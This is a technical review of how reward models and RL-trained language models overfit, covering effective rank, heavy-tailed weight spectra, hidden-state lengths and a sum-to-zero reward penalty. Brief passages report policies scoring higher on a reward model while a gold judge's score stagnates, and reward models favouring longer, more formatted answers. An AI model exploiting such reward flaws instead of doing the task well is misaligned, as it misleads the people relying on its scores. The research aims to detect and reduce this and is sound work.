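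The same study found compression with little loss of information in three pairs of base and post-trained Qwen models. The models read tokens generated by a random process with hidden states, and a linear probe estimated the probabilities of those states from the activations. In the later half of the network, effective rank was 12% to 19% lower after post-training, but the probe's best R², the share of variance it explained, changed by at most 0.05.

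They also trained two Qwen base models using reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the category of the predicted letter. Effective rank fell in every run. With a KL penalty, the models' preferences among equally rewarded letters eventually returned to those of the base model, but without one they became 10 to 20 times stronger. The fall in rank therefore did not show whether a model had kept its original preferences or exaggerated them.

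Compression can still make information harder to learn. In small networks trained on similar streams, the less variance a piece of information retained, the more steps a new linear readout needed to learn it (rank correlation −0.93). After a 200-fold drop in variance, the information was still present, but a readout given a fixed amount of training did no better than one on an untrained network. A reward head is also a new linear readout, so if earlier fine-tuning had shrunk the directions that distinguish accurate from inaccurate answers, one epoch of preference training might not be enough to recover them. The comparison is imperfect because the experiment froze the network beneath the readout, whereas preference training usually updates it.

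### Rank-one updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning also leaves a low-rank pattern in the weights. If ΔW is the change in a weight matrix during training, its singular value decomposition is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the σᵢ are its singular values, and the uᵢ and vᵢ are the matching output and input directions. The first term alone is a matrix of rank one. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found that adding only this term, scaled up to the size of the whole update, recovered most of the reasoning gains from RLVR.

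Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) examined what the other terms do in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school math. They compared ordinary training with a version that, every 10 steps, kept only the rank-one part of the accumulated update. Ordinary training earned clearly higher rewards on the training problems, but its test accuracy was only marginally better. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting.

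The rewards came from checking answers, not from a reward model, so this is not overoptimization. The result also rests on one training run per model. Removing the discarded terms also affected safety scores. When Ye and colleagues reduced five finished models to their rank-one updates, four lost 3.8 to 4.5 points on a safety test, while the fifth, which had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, gained 21 points.

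Effective rank would not have revealed this pattern, because the updates still had substantial effective rank and the rank-one part was too small to have much effect until Ye and colleagues scaled it up. Gradients, which determine each training step, do become more concentrated. *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Chen, Zhao and Wen, 2026) found that the top 32 directions of Qwen3-1.7B's gradients held a growing share of the squared length during RLVR. The share did not grow during supervised fine-tuning, and random rewards removed most of the growth.

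A rank-one change σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ to a layer's weights changes its output for an input x by σ₁(v₁·x)u₁, so every output moves along u₁. The average movement shifts the mean output, and differences in movement between inputs change the variance along u₁.

### A shift the ranking loss barely registers

Preference training can produce a large shift of this kind, which barely changes a ranking loss. In *ECHO*, Li and colleagues measured the shift by subtracting the base model's final hidden state from the trained model's at each token of a rejected response, then averaging over tokens and responses. The shifts for preferred and rejected responses had cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.996.

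The shift does harm by changing the token scores, which a matrix computes from the hidden states. Adding the same vector to every hidden state raises some tokens' scores at every position. If the increase for one token exceeds the lead of the base model's top choice, that token can replace it. In the Llama-2-7B policy described earlier, that token was the fragment "textt".

Of 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 14 collapsed in this way within six times the standard training budget. Twelve concentrated on a single token, and the other two cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash". Interventions support the causal explanation. Adding the learned shift to an untrained copy of the base model reproduced the collapse, while random shifts of the same length did not. In a collapsed model, subtracting half of the shift's effect on token scores reduced degenerate outputs from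 100% to 0% on 60 prompts.

This collapse rate applies to a loss that ranks responses by their average log-probability per token, which requires an unusually large gap between scores. The gradient of a ranking loss nearly vanishes once β times the gap reaches about 5. With β = 0.12, the per-token loss reaches that point at a gap of 5/0.12, or about 42 nats per token. Ordinary DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so with β = 0.1 and an average of 182 tokens, it reaches that point at 5/(0.1 × 182), or about 0.3 nats per token. DPO also produced a shared shift, but a much smaller one, and it did not cause collapse even with three times the usual budget.

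In a separate comparison of 17 training runs, all based on Llama-2-7B, runs that ranked held-out responses more accurately tended to generate worse responses. Ranking accuracy had a correlation of −0.78 with the share of prompts on which Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model, scored the run's answer above the base model's, and −0.79 when a second reward model did the scoring. One DPO run ranked 63% of pairs correctly and beat the base model on 68% of prompts, while a run with SimPO, a related method that averages over tokens, ranked 76% correctly and beat it on only 7%. The runs used different losses, which probably explains much of the correlation, and the answers were scored by reward models, not people.

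These results show that ranking accuracy may not reflect a large internal change. They don't imply that accurate reward models are bad, because the SimPO run failed at writing, not at ranking.

### What centering removes

*ECHO* includes no spectra, but the effect of a shared shift on them follows from algebra. If the hidden states have mean μ and covariance Σ, the matrix behind an uncentered spectrum is

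Σ + μμᵀ

Adding a vector b to every hidden state changes the uncentered second-moment matrix from Σ + μμᵀ to Σ + (μ + b)(μ + b)ᵀ. The covariance Σ stays the same, so centered measures do not change. In the uncentered spectrum, the top direction accounts for at least ‖μ + b‖² of the mean squared length, so the stable rank is at most 1 + Tr(Σ)/‖μ + b‖².

Suppose the hidden states vary in 100 directions, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1 in each. Training then adds a shift of length 30 along one of these directions.

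| Measure | Before the shift | After, uncentered | After, centered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, singular values | 100 | 58 | 100 |
| Effective rank, eigenvalues | 100 | 2.2 | 100 |
| Participation ratio | 100 | 1.2 | 100 |
| Stable rank | 100 | 1.1 | 100 |

The uncentered measures suggest a severe collapse, although the differences between texts are unchanged. The opposite error occurs when b partly cancels an existing mean, which raises the uncentered rank. Li and colleagues define their covariance on centered activations, so a shift shared by all texts can't explain the rise in rank they found during DPO.

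Centering removes only the part of the shift that every response shares. If the data contain equal numbers of preferred and rejected responses, and the shifts for the two groups have equal length L and cosine similarity c, the difference between the shifts contributes a variance of L²(1 − c)/2 that remains after centering. With L = 30 and c = 0.996, the remaining variance is 1.8. If it lies along one of the 100 directions, the centered participation ratio falls only to 97. With c = 0.83, the remaining variance is 76.5 and the ratio falls to about 5. In a reward model, some of this variance could be the separation between good and bad responses that training is meant to produce.

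A developer who has the reward model's starting checkpoint can measure the two parts separately by running both checkpoints on the same responses and computing how the average hidden state shifts between checkpoints for the preferred and rejected groups. The dot product of the reward head with the difference between the two shifts then shows how much of that difference affects the reward gap.

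## Can the weights alone show that a model has overfitted?

The weight-based measures researchers have tried so far probably can't show that a reward model has overfitted. A developer can compute them without running any text through the model, which would be most useful for a downloaded reward model whose training data is secret. The best-known measure, the heavy-tail exponent alpha, has correlated with accuracy among related networks, and in one small network it dropped sharply as accuracy on new data collapsed. But the learning rate and the initial weights also affect alpha, and a newer score based on the final layer is the same for every reward model with a single output.

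### Fitting a power law to a weight matrix

Martin and Mahoney set out the theory behind alpha, called heavy-tailed self-regularization, in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Take a weight matrix W with N rows and M columns, where N is at least M. The eigenvalues of WᵀW/N are the squared singular values of W divided by N. If the entries of W were independent random numbers with variance σ², nearly all the eigenvalues would lie between

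σ²(1 − √(M/N))² and σ²(1 + √(M/N))²

For a large square matrix with σ² = 1, this range runs from 0 to 4. Training adds structure to the weights and pushes some eigenvalues far above the upper limit. The theory describes these large eigenvalues, called the tail, with a power law in which the density near λ is proportional to λ^(−α).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Under this law, the i-th largest eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−1/(α−1)), so the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first when α = 2 and about a third when α = 3. Alpha-ReQ, the measure of activations described earlier, corresponds to 1/(α−1), so the two alphas move in opposite directions.

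WeightWatcher, an open-source tool by Martin, estimates α separately for each weight matrix. It tries different cutoffs x_min and keeps the one above which the eigenvalues fit a power law most closely. If n eigenvalues xᵢ lie at or above the cutoff, the estimate is

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min)

For a toy tail of four eigenvalues, 1, 2, 4 and 8, α is 1.96 with a cutoff of 1, 2.44 with a cutoff of 2, and 3.89 with a cutoff of 4. Real tails contain more eigenvalues, but Prakash and Martin (2025) also warn in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* that the fit is very sensitive to the cutoff.

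According to the theory, a matrix with α above about 6 is close to random and undertrained, one between 2 and 6 is healthy, with 2 as the ideal, and one below 2 has overfitted. The lower threshold flags many matrices in ordinary networks. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) covers nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 pretrained architectures, and 10–20% of them had an α below 2. At that rate, 20 to 40 matrices would be flagged as overfitted in a typical network of 200.

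### Early correlations

The first support for the theory came from comparing public models. Martin and colleagues (2021) found that several weight measures, averaged over a network's matrices, strongly predicted the accuracy of image models, according to *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026). One measure was α multiplied by the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. The comparisons worked within groups of related models, and RankMe has the same restriction. Yaoqing Yang and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to language models.

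Other researchers have since built α into training methods. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports that penalties encouraging heavier tails worked better than standard ones. *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (2026) gives layers with heavier tails a lower learning rate and reports substantial gains in language-model pretraining. These results suggest that α contains some information about how training is going, but they don't show that it can identify an overfitted model after training.

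### A late loss of generalization

Prakash and Martin's 2025 experiment provides the clearest case for α as a warning. They trained a small network with three layers of weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, without weight decay, for 10 million steps. The network soon classified every training image correctly, but its accuracy on new images stayed low until about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect.

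| | 100,000 steps | 1 million steps (peak) | 10 million steps (collapse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alpha | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Correlation traps are a second warning sign. WeightWatcher shuffles the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement. The eigenvalues should then fall within the range expected for a random matrix. Prakash and Martin call any eigenvalue still far above this range a correlation trap. A trap can arise when the average entry is far from zero, because shuffling doesn't change the average.

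Four other measures, including the overall size of the weights, did not clearly distinguish the collapse from the earlier phases. But traps also appeared without a collapse. With weight decay, accuracy dipped slightly and then held steady, yet one layer ended up with two traps and the other with one. The network also made 2 million passes through its data (10 million steps of 200 images each), whereas reward models usually make one.

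The threshold did not carry over to a second network. In their follow-up, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) added a small transformer trained on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division). Its accuracy on new sums also collapsed, but α rose above 2 instead of falling below it. They now treat traps as the main sign and α as a weaker one. They also report similar irregularities in OpenAI's open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, which suggests that a large working model can have them too.

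He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, use the quality of the power-law fit instead of the value of α. They trained three English-to-Chinese translation models with 9.6 to 19.2 million parameters and tracked one attention matrix in the first layer. Their rule stops training when the gap between the fit's error and a statistical threshold is most favorable, which requires no validation data. They chose the first-layer matrix after comparing all the attention matrices in two of the three models, so a different architecture might need a different one.

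### Memorization and stable rank

A network can also memorize individual training examples without its accuracy collapsing. Preen and Smith (2026) tested whether weight measures reveal this in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*. They trained small networks of 11 shapes on an image dataset and a table of numerical data, using two learning rates and two levels of weight decay. They measured how well an attacker could work out which examples were in the training set. The attack required 64 comparison models, which the weight measures do not need.

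Networks with higher stable rank leaked more. Stable rank was more strongly related to leakage than the gap between training and test accuracy was, and combining spectral measures with that gap predicted leakage better than either did alone. This improvement is encouraging because an early warning for reward models would have to add information beyond ordinary validation results.

However, a high stable rank means that no direction dominates the matrix, while an α below 2 usually means that a few directions do. The theory associates both extremes with memorization because a nearly random layer has spare capacity, and a layer with very strong structure has fitted its training data too closely. A developer would have to watch for both, and the healthy range between them may differ from one kind of network to another.

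### The learning rate changes alpha too

Zou, Wang and colleagues (*Benchmark Shadows*, 2026) ran one of the few controlled tests on a language model. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch under four conditions and counted how many of its weight matrices had an α between 2 and 6 after training.

| Training condition | Matrices with alpha from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|
| Diverse data | 78.6% |
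| Same data, learning rate kept high | 61.2% |
| First half of training: a tenth of the data, repeated ten times | 81.3% |
| First half of training: data rewritten in common words and forms | 77.2% |

Repeating data is the closest of these conditions to overfitting, and it produced the highest share of "healthy" matrices. The share was already 79.9% at 20,000 steps, before the model returned to diverse data for the second half of training, which could have repaired any damage. Changing the learning-rate schedule had a far larger effect than any change to the data. If two reward models had different schedules, that alone could explain a difference in α between them.

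An average can hide large differences between models. Zou and colleagues found that 69.1% of the matrices in Qwen3-VL-4B and 69.6% of those in AndesVL-4B were in the healthy range. Both are vision-language models built on the same base model, but Qwen3-VL scored 51.6 on MathVision, a test of visual math problems, while AndesVL scored 27.1. AndesVL had more matrices with an α between 6 and 10, but the overall share barely reflected this difference.

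### A quality score from the final layer

In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues, including Mahoney, proposed a new score with a firmer statistical basis. It comes from the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training labels averaged over all the final-layer weights that might have produced them. Assuming a squared-error loss, they proved that when a network fits its training data exactly, the marginal likelihood depends only on the final-layer weights, apart from terms shared by all models trained on the same data.

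For a final layer W with m outputs, the score is

F = (λ/2m) Tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ)

where Tr is the sum of the eigenvalues, det is their product, and λ sets how strongly the calculation favors small weights. Lower scores should mean better models. The λ that minimizes F is m/Tr(WᵀW), and substituting it gives

F = ½(1 + log 2π) + ½ log(A/G)

where A is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean. If the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, A is 2.5, G is 2, and the last term is 0.11. If they are equal, A equals G and the term is zero. At this λ the score therefore favors an even spectrum, so its success would not directly support a low α. Wilson and colleagues connect it to heavy tails only by adding a specific model of how the eigenvalues are distributed.

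| Models | Test | Rank correlation with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Public image classifiers | ImageNet | −0.71 |
| Six Pythia models, 0.41 to 12 billion parameters | LAMBADA | −0.66 |
| Six Qwen3.5 models, 2 to 397 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro | −0.77 |

The image result is the strongest of the three. On image models, the score did much better than the older heavy-tail measures, but it did not work for vision transformers or for models that use dropout (randomly switching off activations) just before the final layer. The language-model results are weak evidence. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. Ranking the models by size would also probably predict accuracy at least as well as the score does.

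The score followed test loss more closely within single training runs, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 for two image classifiers and two Pythia models. But Wilson and colleagues set λ using the checkpoint with the lowest test error, so they had to know the best checkpoint before computing the score. When they chose λ separately at each epoch for the image classifiers, the correlation was poor. They acknowledge that using the method to stop training early would require knowing λ in advance.

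### Replacing layers

A month later, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) argued in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that α and related measures have no real connection to performance. Some of these measures fail because they depend on the size of the weights, which can change without affecting the network's output. In a two-layer ReLU network, for example, multiplying the first layer's weights by a positive number b and dividing the second's by b leaves the output the same but multiplies the first layer's largest eigenvalue by b². Measures that depend on weight size can therefore take almost any value. This rescaling doesn't change α or stable rank, so those two had to be tested another way.

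The test relies on some layers hardly needing their training. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 networks with six layers of weights to recognize handwritten digits. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, and each layer's average α was between 3.8 and 4.8. They then changed one layer at a time, either restoring the weights it had before training or drawing new random ones from the same distribution.

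Restoring the fourth layer's original weights lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, while new random weights lowered it by 87 points, to about what guessing would achieve. But both changes spread α over a similarly wide range, mostly far above 6. Across layers, the average rank correlation in this comparison was −0.05. Six other measures, including stable rank, did no better.

They repeated the random replacement on larger pretrained models, drawing new weights ten times for each layer. The correlation between α and performance was 0.006 for ResNet34, −0.036 for a vision transformer, −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT-2 Large. In the vision transformer and the GPT-2 models, replacing the weights of many layers did little harm to performance, even though it put those layers' α far outside the healthy range.

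However, the restored networks were not exact copies of the originals. After the fourth layer went back to its original weights, the network gave the same answer on about 97% of test images, but its loss rose by 0.32, so its confidence had changed considerably. In a reward model, a similar change could alter the gaps between rewards even if most pairs stayed in the same order.

### Does altering a layer test the right claim?

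Defenders of α could reply that the theory is about layers as training leaves them. If someone erases a layer's training and α rises to 15, the high value correctly indicates an untrained layer. A measure can also predict performance well among ordinary trained models without causing it, just as shoe size predicts children's reading ability without improving it. An early warning only needs to predict.

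This is a good defense of the correlations, but two problems remain. First, layers with the same α can differ enormously in how much they matter, so a bad value doesn't show that the network will perform badly. Second, Mason-Williams and colleagues also trained networks with each layer's singular values fixed from the start, which avoids the objection about altering layers afterward. Networks with an α of 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20 in every layer reached similar accuracy, with the 18 to 20 group at about 90%. Ordinary training reached 96.8%, so fixing the singular values lowered accuracy, but by a similar amount in all three groups.

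They suggest that trained networks usually have an α between 2 and 6 partly because of how developers set the initial weights. In their experiments, networks that started with a higher α tended to finish with a higher one, and some that finished above 6 performed well.

Other evidence suggests that the largest singular values do matter to a model's abilities. Shihab and colleagues deleted the top 1% of singular directions from selected layers of four language models and tested the models on five reasoning benchmarks. The models kept 42% to 89% of their original scores, and in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the deletion did more damage than random edits with a matching spectrum. This shows that those directions are important, but not that the slope of the spectrum measures quality.

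As of early December 2026, Martin, Mahoney and their collaborators do not appear to have published a reply to the critique by Mason-Williams and colleagues. The seven measures in that critique don't include Wilson and colleagues' score, so it doesn't settle whether their score works. The evidence is consistent with α being useful for comparing networks with similar designs and training settings, but it does not support a universal threshold for overfitting.

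### A reward head has only one eigenvalue

Wilson and colleagues' score has a more basic problem with reward models. This is a deduction from their formula, which they did not apply to reward models.

A reward model's final layer is the reward head w, so m = 1 and WᵀW is the number s = ‖w‖². Both the trace and the determinant of a single number are the number itself, so

F = λs/2 − ½ log s + ½ log(2π/λ)

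Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives s/2 − 1/(2λ) = 0, so the best λ is 1/s. Substituting it gives

F = ½ − ½ log s + ½ log(2πs) = ½(1 + log 2π) ≈ 1.42

The length of w cancels out, so every reward model with one output gets a score of 1.42, whether it ranks responses perfectly or at random. The formula with A and G gives the same answer, because the arithmetic and geometric means of a single number are equal.

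If λ were fixed in advance, the length of w would be the only property of the reward model that affected the score. That length barely varied in Hong and colleagues' reward models. With λ = 1, a 2% change from a length of 1 would raise the score by only 0.0004. The length also has little meaning by itself, since doubling w and halving every hidden state would leave all the rewards unchanged.

The other weight measures fail on the reward head too. Its stable rank is always 1, and one eigenvalue is too few to fit a power law. The Pythia results don't apply either, because they come from the output matrix that the reward head replaces. A reward model that predicts several separate ratings would not have this problem, because its final layer has more than one eigenvalue.

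### Inner layers and changes from the base model

The inner layers of a reward model still have full spectra, so a developer can compute α, stable rank or Wilson and colleagues' score for any of them. Wilson and colleagues applied their score to an inner layer of one image classifier and found a correlation of 0.98 with test loss during training, but they again chose λ afterward.

However, most of an inner layer's spectrum comes from pretraining. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how α varies across layers in fine-tuned models with 7 billion parameters. These patterns clearly grouped the models by base model, even though their fine-tuning varied. An unusual α in a reward model may therefore reflect the language model it started from more than its preference training.

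If ΔW is the difference between a matrix's fine-tuned and base weights, none of the matrix's singular values can change by more than the largest singular value of ΔW. Suppose the singular values in the tail run from 5 to 20 and the largest singular value of ΔW is 0.05. None of those in the tail can then change by more than 1%, so α would hardly move. Two reward models built on the same base could therefore have nearly equal values of α and still generalize very differently.

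Even a large change to the weights can leave the alphas looking the same. In layers 2 to 20 of Qwen3-VL-4B, Zou and colleagues found that ΔW for one type of attention matrix was about 1.4 to 1.5 times as large as the base weights. Yet 69.05% of the model's matrices had an α between 2 and 6, the same share as in the base model.

A developer who has the base model can avoid this problem by examining ΔW. Its size shows how far training moved each layer, and its singular values show whether the movement was concentrated in a few directions. The training method affects both measures. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to save memory, limits ΔW to a rank the developer chooses, such as 16. This limit caps the effective rank of ΔW and leaves too few nonzero singular values for a reliable power-law fit.

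The singular vectors of ΔW are probably more informative than its spectrum. *Watch the Weights* reports that the top singular vectors correspond to behaviors a language model learned in fine-tuning, and detects those behaviors by measuring how closely activations align with the vectors. A reward model's developer could read the responses whose activations align most strongly with each vector and check for features such as length or flattery. This gives up the main advantage of weight-based measures, that they need no text, but it doesn't require preference labels.

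## Do reward models that generalize badly have a different effective rank?

They might, but the only direct evidence comes from two reward models. Hong and colleagues compared an ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model with one they trained with an extra penalty. The two had almost the same effective rank on unfamiliar responses, but the ordinary model's was about 30% lower on the training data. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have measured effective rank across many reward models and compared it with their accuracy on new data.

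### Length and angle

Hong and colleagues' explanation of poor generalization starts from the length of the hidden states, not from their rank. The reward w·h can also be written as

r = ‖w‖ ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the reward head and the hidden state. Training could therefore widen the gap between two rewards by lengthening the head, by lengthening the hidden states, or by turning them toward or away from the head.

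The head's length stayed close to 1 in Hong and colleagues' models, so the reward gap Δ can't be much larger than ‖h₊ − h₋‖, the distance between the two hidden states. The hidden states therefore have to move apart for the gap to keep growing. Hong and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss pushes them too far apart, so their lengths become too widely spread, and the model becomes overconfident and loses accuracy on unfamiliar text. They also found that the average hidden-state length in ordinary reward models was sensitive to unseen data.

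The gap between scores can become very large. Skywork, a developer of public reward models, gives an example on the page for its Llama-based 8-billion-parameter model. The model scored a correct answer to a word problem about sharing apples at 13.69 and an incorrect one at −9.19. The Bradley-Terry loss for this gap of 22.9 is about one ten-billionth.

### A penalty on the sum of the rewards

Hong and colleagues' remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization, adds a penalty with weight λ that pulls the sum of the rewards in a training batch toward zero. They intend it to limit extreme rewards and thereby the lengths of the hidden states.

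The penalty acts directly only on the average of a prompt's two rewards, which the Bradley-Terry loss leaves free. If the average is s and the gap is Δ, the rewards are s + Δ/2 and s − Δ/2, and their sum is 2s whatever the gap. A pair with rewards of 10 and −10 adds nothing to the batch's sum, while a pair with rewards of 3 and 1 adds 4. Because batches are random, their sums can all stay near zero only if s is near zero for most prompts.

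An extreme reward is therefore not penalized if the other response in the pair has an equally extreme reward of the opposite sign. The penalty could still narrow the gaps between rewards indirectly, because the same network computes every reward.

The change in offset was large. When Hong and colleagues later trained policies with the two 8-billion-parameter reward models, the ordinary model gave rewards between about −11 and −5, and the penalized model gave rewards between about −1 and 1.

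### The effective ranks

Hong and colleagues computed each model's effective rank on the training data, a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, and on RM-Bench, a test set of response pairs that often differ only subtly.

| Reward model | Training data | RM-Bench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.34 | 33.76 | +10.42 |
| Penalized | 33.45 | 33.59 | +0.14 |

They interpret the ordinary model's large difference as overfitting, a sign that the model failed to capture information that is in general text but missing from its training set.

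We would expect the low effective rank on training data if the Bradley-Terry loss stretches the hidden states of training pairs along the reward head. Stretching in that one direction would be enough to produce it. If one of 34 equal singular values grew to about 12 times the size of the others, the effective rank would fall from 34 to about 23. Stable rank or the variance of the rewards would help show whether this happened, but Hong and colleagues report neither for these models.

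On RM-Bench, however, the two models' effective ranks differ by only 0.17, and the ordinary model's is higher. A developer who measured effective rank only on new responses would have had no warning. Measuring it on the training data as well might give one, but that isn't possible for a downloaded reward model whose training data is secret.

### Other explanations for the gap

Two models can't establish a correlation, because any measure on which they differ will correlate perfectly with any kind of accuracy on which they differ.

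The two models also differ in more than the penalty. The ordinary model is Skywork's public checkpoint, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Hong and colleagues trained the penalized model themselves, and they say they started their reward models from language models they had fine-tuned on a chat dataset. The two models may therefore have had different starting points and training settings, so some of the difference in rank could have existed before any preference training.

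The content of the two datasets is another possible cause. Skywork reports that it kept safety pairs from one source only if an earlier reward model had already ranked them correctly. It also selected many of its other examples because they scored highly on ArmoRM, the reward model used as the gold judge in Hong and colleagues' smaller experiments. This kind of filtering favors pairs that are easy for reward models to rank. A reward model usually places the two responses in an easy pair further apart than those in a subtle one, which raises the variance along the reward head and can lower the effective rank without any overfitting.

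The penalized model's rank hardly changed between the same two datasets, so content could explain the result only if it affected the two models differently. That is possible if the ordinary model has much larger reward gaps. Testing the models on pairs from Skywork's collection that neither had trained on would help settle the question. If the ordinary model's effective rank on those pairs were near 23, content would be the likely cause, and if it were near 34, overfitting would be.

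Hong and colleagues also measured effective rank without first subtracting the mean representation, so the penalty could have changed it just by removing a shared offset. This would explain the whole result only if the ordinary model's offset, relative to the rest of the variation, were larger on the training data than on RM-Bench. Hong and colleagues don't report the averages needed to check this, or how many responses they used. Sample size is a less likely explanation, because it should have affected both models.

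### Which model was more accurate?

Overall, neither was. The table gives accuracy on RM-Bench in percent, with Skywork's checkpoint in the top row.

| Penalty weight λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

With a weight of 0.001, the penalized model gained 4.3 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the worse response is longer or more heavily formatted, and lost 3.4 on its easy pairs, where the better response is. The ordinary model got 47.8% on hard pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it often scored the worse response higher because of its style. The penalty seems to have weakened this preference for length and formatting, which would explain both the gain and the loss.

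Hong and colleagues consider the hard pairs more important. They cite a finding from the RM-Bench paper that accuracy on hard pairs correlates best with the performance of policies trained on the reward model, while accuracy on easy pairs barely correlates with it. If that holds generally, the penalized model is better even though its overall score is the same.

They don't state which penalty weight produced the effective ranks. It was probably 0.001, the value they used for their smaller reward models and for the final policy training. The weight matters because at 0.0001 the model was no better on hard pairs than the ordinary one.

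That weakly penalized model also serves as a useful control, because Hong and colleagues trained it themselves and its accuracy is still within a point of Skywork's checkpoint in every column. Differences in starting point and training settings therefore seem to have had little effect on accuracy, so the gains on hard pairs at higher weights are probably due to the penalty. The effective rank comparison lacks such a control because it includes only one penalized model. If the weakly penalized model also had an effective rank near 33 on the training data, the ordinary model's rank of 23 would more likely be due to how Skywork trained it than to the lack of a penalty.

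The policies trained on the 8-billion-parameter reward models differed mainly in the length of their answers. Hong and colleagues used each reward model to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, then measured how often an AI judge preferred the policy's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-corrected win rate was 8.41% with the ordinary reward model and 9.02% with the penalized one. The penalized model's policy wrote answers 39% shorter on average, which is consistent with a weaker preference for elaborate answers.

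### Is the spread of lengths the better signal?

The evidence about hidden-state lengths covers more models than the evidence about effective rank. Hong and colleagues trained four base models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using five losses. The hinge loss limits how far training pushes the rewards apart, and the normalized loss removes the effect of their overall size. Hong and colleagues expected another loss, BT-DR, to spread the hidden-state lengths even more than the ordinary loss does. The table gives Kendall's tau on new prompts with responses from new sources.

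| Loss | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.507 | 0.557 | 0.609 | 0.587 |
| Hinge | 0.513 | 0.556 | 0.610 | 0.569 |
| Normalized | 0.449 | 0.451 | 0.551 | 0.528 |
| BT-DR | 0.494 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.556 |
| Penalized | 0.521 | 0.557 | 0.631 | 0.611 |

BT-DR did worse than the ordinary loss on every base model, as the length explanation predicts. The hinge loss gave mixed results. The normalized loss did worst. Hong and colleagues conclude that length carries useful information that a reward model should not ignore.

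On responses from new sources, the penalty raised tau by 0.015 on average, or about 0.75 percentage points more pairs in the right order. But it also raised tau by 0.011 on new prompts with responses from familiar sources. The average drop in tau from familiar to new sources was 0.106 with the ordinary loss and 0.102 with the penalty. The penalized models were therefore slightly better in general, but hardly more robust to a change of source.

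The penalty had a clearer benefit when Hong and colleagues trained a policy for five epochs against each of the Qwen2.5 3B reward models. The policy's ArmoRM score kept improving when the reward model had been trained with the penalty. Without the penalty, the ArmoRM score stagnated in the second half of training, even though the policy's score from the reward model continued to rise.

Hidden-state lengths varied by only a few percent within each of the 3-billion-parameter models, which is also a reason to doubt that length is the cause. Suppose a hidden state has a length of 100 and a reward of 2, and the head has a length of 1. Making the hidden state 3% longer raises the reward to 2.06, while turning it 2.3 degrees away from the head lowers the reward to −2. Differences in angle must therefore account for most differences in reward, and the spread of lengths may be a side effect of whatever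 changes the angles.

Hong and colleagues do not report effective ranks for these smaller models. The 20 combinations of loss and base model would have been a much better test than the two larger models, because accuracy varies widely among the 20 and the four conditions separate new prompts from new sources.

### Tests by other researchers

The penalty did not improve average accuracy in an independent test. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, trained reward models based on Gemma-2B on 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench, an older and generally easier benchmark than RM-Bench. Average accuracy was 72.25% with the ordinary loss and 72.23% with the penalty. The penalty lowered accuracy on reasoning pairs from 75.41% to 74.40% and raised it on safety pairs from 77.97% to 78.92%.

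They also tried normalizing the hidden states just before the reward head, which limits differences in their length. Average accuracy stayed at 72.25%. If these differences were the main cause of errors, normalizing should probably have helped. However, unlike Hong and colleagues' tests, RewardBench doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar response sources.

*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for text and images, tests a closely related penalty on the squared sum of the two rewards in each pair, or (2s)² in the notation above. It tries weights from 0 to 0.1 and leaves the penalty out of its default training setup.

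Xie and colleagues propose a different cause of errors, the distance between the two hidden states in a pair. The gradient that the Bradley-Terry loss sends to the reward head has a length of exactly

σ(−Δ) ‖h₊ − h₋‖

If the model is equally wrong about two pairs of responses, a pair whose hidden states are 20 units apart gives the head a gradient ten times as large as a pair whose hidden states are 2 units apart. Responses that differ only by one logical mistake tend to have similar hidden states, so the model learns little from them. On RewardBench, reasoning pairs were the closest together and produced the smallest gradients.

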